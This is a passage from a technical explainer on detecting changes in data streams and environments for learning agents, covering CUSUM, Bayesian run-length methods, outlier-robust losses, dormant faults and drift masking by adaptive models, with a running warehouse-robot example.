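Waiting for five extra readings, which takes less than a tenth of a second, reduces false alarms from one every few minutes to one every few months. Smaller changes take longer to detect because the evidence in each reading shrinks with the square of the change. If ice slowed the robot by only 0.15 metres per second, a detector designed for that drop would need about 20 readings to reach a threshold of 10.

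Among detectors with the same average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay, as measured by Lorden (1971). Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) credit the proof to Moustakides (1986) in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*. The proof assumes that the readings are independent and that the designer knows both $f_0$ and $f_1$.

Delays are much longer when the detector has less direct evidence. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) fed detectors the errors of a classifier as the rule linking inputs to labels gradually changed. With naive Bayes, a simple classifier, CUSUM took an average of 2,858 examples to detect a change and went 91,195 examples between false alarms. ADWIN, which compares older and newer stretches of data, took 518 examples but gave a false alarm every 9,728. CUSUM missed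 60 percent of the changes and ADWIN missed 40 percent.

These figures also depended heavily on the classifier. When Iovine and colleagues replaced naive Bayes with a decision tree, CUSUM's delay fell to 975 examples. The same change reduced the time between false alarms from 238,456 examples to 1,408 for DDM, the popular error-based detector that Oda also tested. A detector's false-alarm rate on one model's errors is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another's. Across 16 streams, the ten detectors Iovine and colleagues compared generally did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones.

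### Estimating the time since the last change

CUSUM gives one number and an alarm, whereas Bayesian online change-point detection keeps a probability for each possible length of time since the last change. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) traces the method to 2007 papers by Adams and MacKay and by Fearnhead and Liu, who developed it independently.

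The time since the last change is the run length, $r_t$. At each step there are only two possibilities. Either the current run continues and $r_t = r_{t-1} + 1$, or a change occurs and $r_t = 0$. The designer chooses the probability of a change, written $H$ below. The method then updates the joint probability of each run length and all the readings so far:

$$p(r_t, x_{1:t}) = \sum_{r_{t-1}} p(x_t \mid \text{run})\; H(r_t \mid r_{t-1})\; p(r_{t-1}, x_{1:t-1})$$

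The term $p(x_t \mid \text{run})$ is the forecast for the new reading, based only on earlier readings from the same run. A run of 1,000 dry readings gives a narrow forecast around 1.0. A run that has just begun has no earlier readings, so its forecast covers every speed the designer thought possible. Run lengths whose forecasts fit the new reading well become more probable, and the others become less probable.

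Suppose the chance of a change is 0.001 per step, and a change could take the robot's average speed anywhere from 0 to 1.5 metres per second. After a long run in dry conditions, the robot gets a series of readings of exactly 0.7. The odds of a new run against the old one are only 0.002 after the first low reading, but reach about 2.5 after the fifth and 17 after the sixth. The odds rise slowly at first because the new run's forecast is vague, then faster as each low reading sharpens that forecast around 0.7.

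Unlike CUSUM, the method does not require knowing in advance what the readings will be like after the change. The computation it needs would grow with the length of the stream, because each step adds a possible run length. Users therefore normally keep only the most probable run lengths, and Altamirano and colleagues keep 50.

### Why detectors invent changes

Both methods can fail on a single bad reading. Suppose the robot is on dry ground and a loose connector causes one reading of 0.1, six standard deviations below the average. That reading adds 10 to the CUSUM score, enough on its own to reach a threshold of 10. In the Bayesian calculation, the odds of a new run against the old one jump to about 12,000 to 1.

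The detector mistakes an outlier for a lasting change because neither calculation allows for outliers. Under a bell-shaped curve, a reading six standard deviations out is about 66 million times less likely than one at the centre. A new run could have almost any average, so it explains the reading far better, even after allowing for how rare changes are. When the next reading is 1.0 again, the most likely explanation becomes a second change, back to normal, so the detector reports two task changes when the only cause was a loose connector.

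Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, study this problem in a family of methods that divide the readings into segments. Each segment has its own level $\theta$, and the method picks the division with the lowest total cost:

$$\sum_{\text{segments}} \Big( \min_{\theta} \sum_{i \in \text{segment}} \gamma(y_i; \theta) + \beta \Big)$$

The loss $\gamma$ measures how badly the level fits a reading $y_i$, and the penalty $\beta$ discourages extra segments. The usual loss is the squared distance, which corresponds to assuming Gaussian noise.

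If we measure distances in standard deviations and set the penalty for each change, $\beta$, to 10, leaving the reading of 0.1 in the dry segment adds a loss of $6^2 = 36$. Giving the reading its own segment removes that loss but splits the stream in three, which adds two penalties, or 20. The division with the lowest total therefore has a change just before the outlier and another just after it.

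Statisticians have long used losses that grow more slowly for large errors, such as the Huber loss, which grows linearly once the distance passes a limit. With a standard limit of 1.345, the same outlier adds about 14 to the total loss, so the method leaves it in the dry segment. But an outlier more than about 8 standard deviations out would again add over 20. Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that if the loss grows without bound, then however large the penalty, a sufficiently extreme reading gets its own segment in the division with the lowest total of loss and penalties.

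Only a bounded loss prevents a single outlier, however extreme, from being mistaken for two changes. The recommended biweight loss equals the squared distance up to a limit $K$ and stays at $K^2$ beyond it. With $K = 3$, a reading adds at most 9 to the total loss, so a lone outlier can never outweigh two change penalties of 10 each.

Bounding the loss delays detection. If the loss per reading never exceeds some bound, every segment the method finds must be longer than $\beta$ divided by that bound, because a shorter one could not reduce the loss enough to offset its penalty. Fearnhead and Rigaill tested the method on a well-known set of measurements from a probe lowered into a borehole. The level jumps when the probe enters a new layer of rock, and the data also contain short spells of very low readings. With squared loss, the method could not distinguish those spells from new layers, but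 with the biweight loss it found all the obvious changes and did not mark any of the spells as changes. The settings they used imply a minimum segment of 18 readings. In an analysis that took the readings in order, the method detected most changes after 21 to 27 readings and the faintest after 40.

A bounded loss can also hide real changes. In one simulation, the true level alternated between two values, in segments only slightly longer than the minimum length. The method did poorly because it could fit the data reasonably well by treating every second segment as a group of outliers. It also makes the opposite error, reporting a change when there is none, if outliers cluster around one value for longer than the minimum segment length.

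That last condition shows that, besides persistence, agreement among the surprising readings is also evidence of a lasting change. Some older robust tests ignore this agreement. They cap each reading's influence and then add up the results, so a scattered group of low readings counts as much as a tight one. The segment method gives more weight to the tight group because a single new level fits it well. This helps when a loose connector produces random low values, but it hurts when a sensor consistently reads 30 percent low, because those readings agree as closely as readings from ice.

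The borehole data also show that a detector's success depends little on what caused the outliers. Fearnhead and Rigaill attribute the periods of low readings to malfunctions of the probe. Altamirano and colleagues, who use the same measurements, attribute the outliers to short-term events in geological history, such as floods, earthquakes and volcanic activity. Both methods successfully ignore the outliers, but if the second explanation is right, they are discarding accurate readings of rock that a geologist might want to know about, rather than faulty data.

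### Making the Bayesian method robust

A Bayesian detector has no explicit loss to replace, but the same idea applies to how it learns from each reading. In ordinary Bayesian updating, a reading changes the estimate of a run's average and spread through its likelihood, and an extreme reading can change it without limit. Altamirano and colleagues replace the likelihood with a different measure of fit:

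$$\pi(\theta \mid x_{1:T}) \propto \pi(\theta)\, \exp\big(-\omega\, T\, \widehat{\mathcal{D}}(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\pi(\theta)$ is the belief about the run's parameters $\theta$ before any readings, $T$ is the number of readings, and $\omega$ controls how fast the belief responds to them. $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ measures the mismatch between the model and the data by comparing the slopes of their log-probability curves, and it gives each reading a weight that falls with its distance from typical values. For a bell-shaped model with readings measured in standard deviations, the recommended formula gives a weight of $1/(1+z^2)$ to the squared mismatch at distance $z$. A reading two standard deviations out gets a weight of 1/5, and the robot's reading of 0.1, which is six standard deviations out, gets 1/37. The squared mismatch grows like $z^2$, so the weighted mismatch stays bounded, much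 like the biweight loss.

An earlier robust version of the method used a different measure of mismatch and needed slow approximations at every step. With the new measure, the updates stay exact for many common models, and the method ran more than ten times faster in the experiments.

In the flash crash of April 2013, the Dow Jones index fell by 150 points within seconds and then recovered, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. The standard method reported three changes that day, and the robust one reported none. Altamirano and colleagues also ran both methods on artificial streams of 600 readings with six changes and 2 percent outliers. About 91 percent of the changes the robust method reported were real, compared with 60 percent for the standard method. The robust method also found 88 percent of the true changes, while the standard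 method found 83 percent.

They conclude that robustness caused no delay, although the average delay was 1.64 readings for the robust method and 1.05 for the standard one. With only ten runs, that difference could easily be chance. A bigger concern for a robot is that they set the weights in all their experiments using a typical value estimated from the full data set, including readings that had not yet arrived. They report that the method was not very sensitive to this choice. Their proof of robustness also covers only the estimates within a run. The forecasts that determine the run length still come from the original model, so the evidence that the whole detector resists outliers comes from the experiments.

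### When outliers can hide a change completely

All these methods leave open how well any detector could do. Tang and colleagues answer this for a change in the average of a stream that also contains outliers. They assume that each reading $X_i$ comes from the mixture

$$Q_i = (1-\varepsilon_i)\,F_i + \varepsilon_i\,H_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \le \varepsilon$$

With probability $1-\varepsilon_i$, each reading is genuine and follows $F_i$. Otherwise it is contaminated and follows $H_i$, which can be any distribution and can differ at every step. The contamination level $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of contaminated readings allowed. After $\Delta$ readings, the average of the genuine readings shifts by $\kappa$. The detector must keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below $\alpha$.

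Their theorem divides the problem into four regimes. The table lists them assuming only that the genuine noise has bounded variance. It gives sizes in units of the noise and omits constants.

| Size of the change $\kappa$ | At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Order of the best delay | What limits detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$ | Below 0.22 | No reliable detection | Outliers, or too few readings before the change |
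| From there to 1 | 0.22 to 1 | $\log(\Delta/\alpha)/\kappa^2$ | Ordinary noise |
| From 1 to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 1 to 4.5 | $\log(\Delta/\alpha)/(2\log\kappa)$ | Extreme but genuine readings |
| Above $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | Above 4.5 | $\log(\Delta/\alpha)/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Outliers |

In the second row, as in CUSUM, halving the change quadruples the delay. In the bottom row, a larger change no longer shortens the delay, because any one reading might be an outlier however extreme it is, so the detector has to wait for several. The same was true in the odds example, where each extra surprising reading multiplied the odds by 100 because an outlier had a probability of 0.01. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, each one multiplies them by about 20.

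The top row contains the most important result, and its proof uses a simple construction. Suppose one reading in twenty is contaminated, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Before the change, the depot robot always moves at 1.0 metre per second, but a loose connector makes the contaminated readings come back as zero. After the change, the connector no longer affects the mix of readings, but the wheels lose all grip at one reading in twenty and the robot actually stops for that instant. Its true average speed has fallen from 1.0 to 0.95, but the readings have the same distribution as before, with 95 percent at 1.0 and 5 percent at zero.

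No detector can reliably find a change this small, because the outliers can leave no sign of it in the data. Tang and colleagues prove that there is always some arrangement of the outliers under which any detector has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ of never raising an alarm, however many readings it receives. Here $\alpha$ is the detector's allowed false-alarm probability, so a detector allowed 5 percent has at least a 95 percent chance of missing the change.

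Their exact limit for noise with a standard deviation of at most $\phi$ is $\phi\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, or 0.16 standard deviations at a contamination level of 0.05. The limit is lower if the designer can rule out extreme genuine readings. Otherwise, the only remedy is to reduce the contamination itself, and cutting the share of bad readings to a quarter halves the limit. A better connector would therefore help the robot more than waiting longer.

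This describes the worst case. Real outliers rarely imitate a change so exactly, and a detector may find much smaller shifts when they don't. Tang and colleagues also give a detector that matches their limits apart from logarithmic factors. It repeatedly compares the earliest readings with the latest ones, using medians for short stretches and a more elaborate robust average for long ones. In a simulation with 10 percent outliers and a change after 600 readings, shifts of up to 0.03 standard deviations raised no more alarms than no shift. This result doesn't isolate the effect of outliers, because a shift that small would be very hard to detect with only 600 earlier readings, even in clean data.

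Two assumptions limit how well the theorem applies to a robot. The detector needs an upper limit for $\varepsilon$ in advance, and a cautiously high limit makes it slower to detect a change. More importantly, the model assumes that the readings are independent and that each has only a small chance of being bad. A sensor that fails permanently violates this assumption because every later reading is bad, so a detector built for this model would report the failure as a change in the world.

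### Telling a new normal from an anomaly

In many applications, a pattern over many readings matters far more than any single reading. Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, give the example of a heart monitor. When someone goes from standing to running, the trace changes to a faster rhythm with larger swings, which is healthy. If the same person has an arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm, their heartbeat may suddenly become rapid and uncoordinated during the run. The monitor should accept the first change and flag the second, which it can do only by comparing each stretch of the trace with what is normal for the current activity.

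This difficulty has been called drift-anomaly ambiguity, and it arises in two ways. While one normal pattern is replacing another, the data are a mixture of the two and match neither. An anomaly that keeps recurring can also look regular enough to be the start of a new normal pattern.

The AnDri method keeps a library of normal patterns, each with two thresholds. The distance threshold sets how closely a stretch of data must resemble the pattern to count as a full match. It equals the average distance among the pattern's training examples plus three standard deviations. The frequency threshold sets how well recent data as a whole must match the pattern for the pattern to stay active. AnDri measures this over a recent window, normally 20 times the length of the stretches it compares, and counts stretches just outside the distance threshold as partial matches.

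A new stretch of data gets an anomaly score equal to its distance from the nearest active pattern. So a summer rainfall pattern can be normal in August and anomalous in January, even though it stays in the library all year. If no pattern is active, AnDri searches the recent window for a group of similar stretches. If it finds a large enough group that differs from every known pattern, it adds the group to the library and treats the event as drift. Otherwise the new stretch gets the maximum anomaly score.

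Park and colleagues compared AnDri with six other detectors that process data as they arrive. Their main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal stretch, so guessing would give 0.5. On four datasets on rainfall, road traffic, computer servers and air temperature, AnDri scored between 0.77 and 0.96, while the best other detector on each scored between 0.64 and 0.84. During periods of drift, AnDri's false positive rate was 76 percent lower on average. On two datasets with many measurements at once, a method called CANDI matched or beat AnDri, partly because AnDri analyzes each measurement separately. None of the test datasets contained heartbeats.

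On the rainfall data, AnDri's alarms were unreliable despite its good ranking. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, was 0.29. If those two shares were equal, about seven in ten alarms would be false and the detector would miss about seven in ten anomalies.

AnDri also needs time to recognise a new pattern. The first stretches after a change get high anomaly scores because the right pattern is not yet active, or not yet in the library. Park and colleagues suggest waiting for a little more data before deciding whether each stretch is anomalous, which reduces false alarms but delays detection.

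The two thresholds guard against outliers and brief anomalies, but a lasting fault can pass both. If the robot's speed sensor starts reading 30 percent low and stays that way, its output may form a large group of similar stretches, which AnDri would then add to its library of normal patterns. An arrhythmia lasting hours could enter the library the same way. The minimum group size gives some protection. When Park and colleagues set it very low, short bursts of abnormal rain at a wet weather station began to count as normal. A higher minimum prevents this but makes the detector slower to accept a real change.

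Updating a detector as conditions change does not necessarily make it better at finding anomalies. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) compared 10 methods that keep updating with methods that train on an initial batch of data and then stay fixed. The comparison used 200 real recordings from fields such as medicine, industry and spaceflight. In most settings the fixed methods were significantly more accurate. The gap was narrower on 73 recordings in which the data had drifted, but the updating methods were still not more accurate.

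Parrino and colleagues think a good representation of patterns over time matters more than constant updating. Many of the updating methods were designed to find isolated odd points, so the comparison does not show that updating itself is harmful. The researchers built the collection of drifting recordings because existing benchmarks rarely cover drift and anomalies together.

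## How do the agent's own actions hide or create changes?

The depot robot's readings depend on its policy, because it measures speed only on ground it drives over and only for commands it gives. A large change that affects only other ground or other commands will therefore not appear in its data. By contrast, a borehole probe or a weather station gauge produces the same readings whatever the detector does.

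### Changes the current policy never meets

Suppose the robot also has a lift for putting parcels on high shelves, but all of this winter's deliveries go to ground level. In December the lift's motor weakens to 35 percent of its normal strength. The policy always sends the lift a command of zero, and 35 percent of zero is zero, so the readings match those of a healthy robot. The fault starts to matter in February, when the depot gives the robot a job that involves high shelves.

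Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change dormant. They give each mechanism in a machine, such as a motor, an effectiveness of at most 1. A change in mechanism $i$ is dormant under the current policy $\pi_0$ if

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi_0}_{0,\mathbf{1},T} = \mathbb{P}^{\pi_0}_{i,\mathbf{g},T} \quad \text{for every } T \text{ from } \tau \text{ to } R-1$$

Each side is the probability distribution over trajectories, which are full records of states and actions up to step $T$. On the left, every mechanism has an effectiveness of 1. On the right, mechanism $i$ has the lower value given in the list $\mathbf{g}$. The change happens at step $\tau$, and the agent learns its next task at step $R$. The two sides are equal if, in every state, the policy never takes an action whose outcome the change affects.

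Waiting longer doesn't help, because every reading is exactly as likely after the change as before it. The CUSUM score therefore stays the same, and no other statistic computed from the same data can detect the change any better.

Whether a change is dormant depends on the agent's policy as well as the fault. A policy that used the lift would reveal the weak motor at the first shelf. Beneficial changes can also be dormant. In Balloch's experiments, the lava became safe, but the agent never stepped on it.

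Wibowo and colleagues give an example of a change that stays hidden until the agent acts. At first, 70 percent of episodes begin with the agent on the left, and the camera image is accurate. Later, only 30 percent begin there, but the image is mirrored. The camera still shows "left" 70 percent of the time, so the first images don't reveal the change. Once the agent moves, it can notice that its movements look reversed.

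Exact dormancy is the extreme case; more often, the policy tries an action so rarely that evidence about it builds up very slowly. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes this worse. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) points out that an agent in a fixed environment picks poor actions less and less often, whereas one in a changing environment needs to explore more. For example, a robot that has settled on route A gets no data on whether repairs have made route B better.

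### Finding a weak motor before the robot needs it

Nguyen and Huynh's method looks for dormant faults before the agent knows its next task. It uses a library of short test movements, each of which exercises one mechanism, and a learned model of how the healthy machine responds. After each test it computes a score:

$$S = \frac{\langle \mathbf{r}, \mathbf{h} \rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the difference between the actual response and the healthy prediction, and $\mathbf{h}$ is the difference that a standard fault, normally an effectiveness of 0.35, would make. The score is high when the response differs from the healthy one in the way that fault would cause. A lift platform that rises too slowly would score highly, but one that shakes from side to side in the wind would not.

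The method sorts the scores into a few categories, five in the main experiments, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each mechanism is at fault. It chooses each test by how much that test should reduce the risk to likely future tasks, relative to the resources it requires. It keeps testing until the evidence justifies an alarm or time runs out.

After locating the fault, the robot also needs an estimate of how much strength the motor has left. The method rescales the score so that a healthy motor gives about 0 and the standard fault gives about 1. A motor at 60 percent strength would give about 0.6. The method uses this number only if the test result is more likely with the fault than with a healthy motor. Errors in this severity estimate cannot affect the search for the faulty mechanism, which never uses it.

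After an alarm, the robot makes a few more tests, at most two in the main benchmark, and then strengthens its commands to the weak motor. If $G$ is the motor's uncertain effectiveness, it multiplies the commands by

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G]}{\mathbb{E}[G^2]}$$

If the robot is certain that the motor is at half strength, it doubles the commands. If half strength and full strength are equally likely, $c = 0.75/0.625 = 1.2$, so the correction is much smaller.

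The method then predicts the return for each possible task, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and computes a lower bound:

$$L = \mu - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

The true return should fall below the lower bound $L$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The benchmark sets $\alpha$ to 0.1, which puts $L$ three standard deviations below the predicted return. The robot takes on the task if $L$ is at least 0.85, where 1 is perfect performance. Otherwise it abstains and uses a fallback policy. For example, if the predicted return is 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.02, $L$ is 0.88 and the robot takes on the task. If the standard deviation is 0.04 instead, $L$ is 0.82 and the robot abstains.

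Nguyen and Huynh's main benchmark has six simulated robots, each of which initially uses one motor and leaves the rest idle. In 80 percent of trials, one idle motor dropped to 35 percent effectiveness. The robot could run a test every five rounds, so it had about five chances on average between the fault and the new task. Nguyen and Huynh compared their method with seven other ways of choosing tests.

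| Simulated robot | Idle motors | Faults detected | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75.0% | 33.5% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 32.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 24.0% |

Detection was worst on the robots with the most idle motors, probably because five tests cannot cover sixteen motors. In a separate experiment on four of the robots, the method detected 20 percent of faults when it had two chances to test after the change, and 69 percent when it had six.

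The method earned the highest return on four of the six robots, with the largest gain on Hopper, from 0.89 to 0.99. But better detection does not guarantee better decisions. On Ant, an alternative that detected only 6 percent of faults earned a slightly higher return.

The lower bounds should have failed at most 10 percent of the time, but they failed 15 percent of the time on four of the robots and 27 percent of the time on two simulated walking tasks with fault severities missing from the calibration data. When Nguyen and Huynh used every severity reading in the same walking tests, including those that fitted a healthy motor better, failures rose only to 29 percent, while abstentions fell from 64 to 15 percent. Excluding those readings therefore made the robot abstain much more often without making the bounds much more reliable.

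The method assumes that at most one mechanism changes. If the cold weakens both the lift and a wheel motor in the same week, none of its hypotheses covers both faults, and it will select whichever single fault fits best. It also assumes that the response weakens roughly in proportion to the fault. On a simulated battery pack that violated this assumption, the method's confidence in a wrong estimate grew. On a simulated power grid, the correction for a severe fault could require more than a generator could deliver.

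All the experiments ran in simulation, where each test could start from a saved state. A real robot can't return to a saved state, and any difference in its starting state adds error to the comparison. Nguyen and Huynh state that their bounds are not formal safety guarantees.

### When the agent changes and the world does not

An agent's data can also change when the world stays the same. In its first weeks, the depot robot drives mostly near its charging dock, because its policy is too poor to get much further. As it improves, it starts to reach the gravel by the far gate. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a normal effect of learning in a fixed environment. The states an agent visits follow the distribution

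$$d_\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(S_t = s \mid \pi)$$

which gives less weight to states the agent reaches later. Even if the transition probabilities never change, $d_\pi$ can change whenever the policy $\pi$ does.

Suppose the robot's world model has an average error of 0.05 metres per second on tarmac and 0.20 on gravel. Its overall error is 0.065 when gravel makes up 10 percent of its driving and 0.14 when gravel makes up 60 percent. This shift towards gravel is virtual drift caused by the robot's own progress. A detector that monitors the average error would register more than a doubling, even though the floor, motors and sensors are the same as before.

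Policies can also change very quickly. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that score each action and normally take the highest-scoring one. In a typical setup where agents learned to play Atari games, the highest-scoring action changed in a large fraction of states within a handful of learning updates. A detector that compares this hour's data with the last hour's may therefore be comparing data from two quite different policies.

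Wibowo and colleagues do not count ordinary policy updates as a shift. In their example, obstacles move one square at every step under a fixed rule. The observations change constantly, but no shift occurs because the rule that generates them stays the same. A shift occurs if the obstacles start to move two squares at a time, because the rule has then changed.

A detector has only the data, but it can compare errors made under similar conditions, for instance by checking the error on gravel only against earlier errors on gravel. This works if the robot's inputs include everything that affects the outcome. Suppose the yard often has frost at dawn that the camera cannot show, and the robot learns to start early because early starts earn more reward. It will then drive on frost more often, so the same image and command will lead to a low speed more often, even though frost at dawn is no more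 common than before.

These self-made changes can still do lasting damage. Igl and colleagues trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes through a dataset and altered the data during the first 1,000. In one version, the classifier began with a small part of the dataset and gradually received the rest, much as an agent reaches new places over time. Its final accuracy on the training images was hardly affected, but it did significantly worse on new images, even after 1,500 passes through the full dataset.

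One proposed remedy for agents is to periodically train a fresh network to imitate the current one, then continue with the fresh network. This improved performance on unseen levels of several games. The same method might help the depot robot, by addressing a problem in its network rather than a change in the yard.

### How learning can erase the evidence

Many detectors watch a model's errors, but a model that keeps learning makes those errors shrink. Suppose the yard freezes and the robot's speed predictions are suddenly wrong by 0.3 metres per second. A simple detector adds up the errors and raises an alarm when the total reaches 2. (This example ignores noise.)

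| How much of the error the model corrects after each reading | Largest possible total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 7th reading |
| 10% | 3.0 | 11th reading |
| 20% | 1.5 | Never |

The missed alarm may do little harm if the cause is ice, because the model has learned something true. But if a speed sensor is failing, the model has learned to predict its false readings, which removes the evidence that they are false.

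*The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in classifiers. It used an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that learns from every example and replaces outdated trees. A separate CUSUM detector monitored the forest's errors. At a threshold of 25, the detector caught 92 percent of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but only 4 percent of changes that raised it by 50 points.

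The detector missed larger changes more often because the forest recovered from them faster. Its score peaked at about 33 on average when the error rate jumped by 19 to 25 points, but at only 19 when the error rate jumped by 50 points. With a threshold of 50, the detector missed nearly every change of any size. With a threshold of 8, it caught most changes above 15 points but would have raised too many false alarms on noisy data.

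Minato and colleagues then switched off parts of the forest's learning to see which part removed the evidence. Ordinary updates to the existing trees accounted for 98.6 percent of the reduction in error, and the first replacement of a tree for only 0.7 percent. That small reduction could still keep a detector near its threshold from catching a change. For one size of change, the detector caught 49 of 100 changes when the forest could not replace trees, 18 when it could make only the first replacement, and none when it could replace trees freely.

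The choice of detector made a large difference. On 1,080 simulated financial streams, a close relative of CUSUM detected 932 changes when it monitored a single ordinary decision tree, but none when it monitored the adaptive forest. ADWIN, which does not add up errors, detected 1,063 when it monitored the adaptive forest. Using a forest that did not adapt also made the changes detectable again, but that forest was only about 75 percent accurate after the largest change in a separate test, compared with 98 percent for the adaptive forest.

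Adaptation can also cause false alarms. On a real data stream with one gradual change, the detector raised 86 alarms when monitoring the adaptive forest and 7 when monitoring the single tree. Minato and colleagues attribute the extra alarms to bursts of mistakes from new trees that entered the forest before they had learned enough.

The classifiers in these experiments received the correct answer after every prediction. A world model similarly receives the next observation a moment after predicting it, and the same arithmetic of adding up shrinking errors applies. But Minato and colleagues left tests of neural networks trained by gradient descent, which may adapt much more slowly than trees, to future work. They also did not test agents whose predictions affect what data arrive next. Masking is therefore a plausible risk for a robot with a fast-learning world model, but the size of that risk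 is unknown.

One possible safeguard against masking is to keep a frozen copy of the world model for monitoring while another copy learns. The frozen copy's errors would not fade after a change, but they would also grow when an improving policy took the robot to places that copy had never learned about. This would bring back the false alarms from gravel.

### Testing for change on purpose

A repeated test can avoid this trade-off. If the robot drives the same ten metres with the same command every morning, improvements in its delivery policy don't affect the test, and the engineers can compare the results from different mornings.

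*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) builds regular tests for changes into a learning algorithm. At set intervals, the agent spends an episode choosing actions uniformly at random. The data from these episodes goes only to the change detector, not to the learner. If the detector finds a change in the rewards or transitions, the agent starts learning from scratch. The algorithm's regret grows at nearly the best possible rate if changes are far enough apart and the random actions can reach the states where they occur.

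More frequent tests detect changes sooner but lose more reward. Suppose route A gives a reward of 0.8 per delivery and route B gives 0.5, and the robot needs 20 deliveries on B to detect an improvement there. If it tries B once in every 100 deliveries, it loses an average of 0.003 in reward per delivery and takes 2,000 deliveries to detect the improvement. If it tries B once in every 10, it loses an average of 0.03 per delivery but takes only 200 deliveries.

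Covering every possible change also requires many records. In the worst case, DARLING has to keep a separate record of rewards for every combination of state, action and step. An environment with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode needs 8,000 of these records, plus 800,000 for the transitions.

A well-chosen test can detect a change and also distinguish between causes that look the same in ordinary driving. Suppose the depot robot drives ten metres, gently enough that its wheels would grip even on ice, and a marker on the ground shows when it has arrived.

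| Cause of the usual low reading | Speed reading in the gentle test | Time to cover ten metres |
|---|---|---|
| Icy floor | Normal | Normal |
| Worn motor | 30% low | 43% longer |
| Failing speed sensor | 30% low | Normal |

This test separates the causes in one short drive, which no number of ordinary readings of 0.7 could have done. It works because someone knew how the causes differ and gave the robot an independent way to measure distance.

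In *GalilAI*, Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) try to have an agent discover such tests for itself. Their motivating example is an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in many crosswinds. If an engine fails, the agent may mistake the effect for a strong wind and send more fuel to the engines, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might instead swing the nose from side to side and conclude from the weak response that an engine has a fault.

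One method separates factors that varied during training, such as the wind, from factors that stayed constant, such as the health of the engines. A new value of a varied factor is still part of the task, but a change in a constant factor takes the agent outside it. The agent first collects the training environments that most resemble its present situation. If a robot arm cannot lift a block, for example, these will be the environments with heavy blocks. The agent then searches for a sequence of actions that splits the collected environments and the present one into two clearly separate groups. If the present environment ends up in a group of its own, the agent concludes that something outside the task has changed, and it could then hand control to a person.

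Sontakke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with ten runs for each combination of conditions. In tests with a three-fingered robot, it never raised a false alarm and detected every change in how often the robot received sensor data. Small changes were harder to detect. On two walking robots, for example, the method often missed a 20 percent change in body mass.

The tests the agents invented show why experiments can be dangerous. One agent let itself fall to measure gravity. Others did headstands to test their own weight, or front flips in the wind. These tests are informative and harmless in a simulator, but a real robot could break itself or hurt someone nearby. The search rewards actions only for how well they separate the environments, so it doesn't discourage dangerous tests.

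Nguyen and Huynh's tests are much gentler, since each is a short pulse to one motor, but weaker pulses give less information. When they raised the pulse strength from 0.10 to 0.35, the average error in the estimated motor strength fell from 0.26 to 0.18. Even a small pulse can be dangerous. In one of their driving simulations, the idle mechanisms were the brakes and the steering, and testing those on a real car in traffic could cause the accident the test was meant to prevent. They leave tests with explicit safety limits to future work.

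The depot robot could do its tests unloaded, in an empty corner of the yard, before the working day begins. That would make an accident much less likely, and the tests could still reveal a dead lift motor or a sensor that reads 30 percent low. They would not reveal ice by the far gate, or a motor that weakens only under a full load, because a test can reveal only changes that affect the conditions it is run in.

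## What do working detectors do when predictions fail?

A deliberate test can distinguish ice from a failing sensor, but most working detectors never run one. They watch the data from ordinary operation, usually by comparing a model's predictions with what then happened. When something looks wrong, these systems either start new learning or raise an alarm, after which the agent stops or falls back on something safer. After a run of speed readings of 0.7, the depot robot would retrain itself under the first design and park under the second, whatever had caused the readings.

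### A new model for each surprise

The learning approach goes back at least to 2006, when Bruno da Silva and others published a method that kept several models of a simple environment and added another when none of them predicted well. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) extended the idea to simulated robots with continuous movements. Its method, MBCD, keeps an ensemble of neural networks for each task encountered to predict the next state and reward. A version of CUSUM tests whether any stored model, or a hypothetical new one, fits the data better than the current model. If a stored model fits clearly better, the agent switches to it and its policy. If the hypothetical model does, the agent adds a model and trains a new policy, starting from a copy of the old policy.

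Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with a joint malfunction, a headwind and a new target speed. The method detected changes within a few steps and reused its old models when familiar conditions returned. It used its normal model for the headwind, because the wind barely altered how the robot moved and one policy could handle both conditions. It created separate models for the joint malfunction and the new target speed, although the first is a fault and the second is a new instruction.

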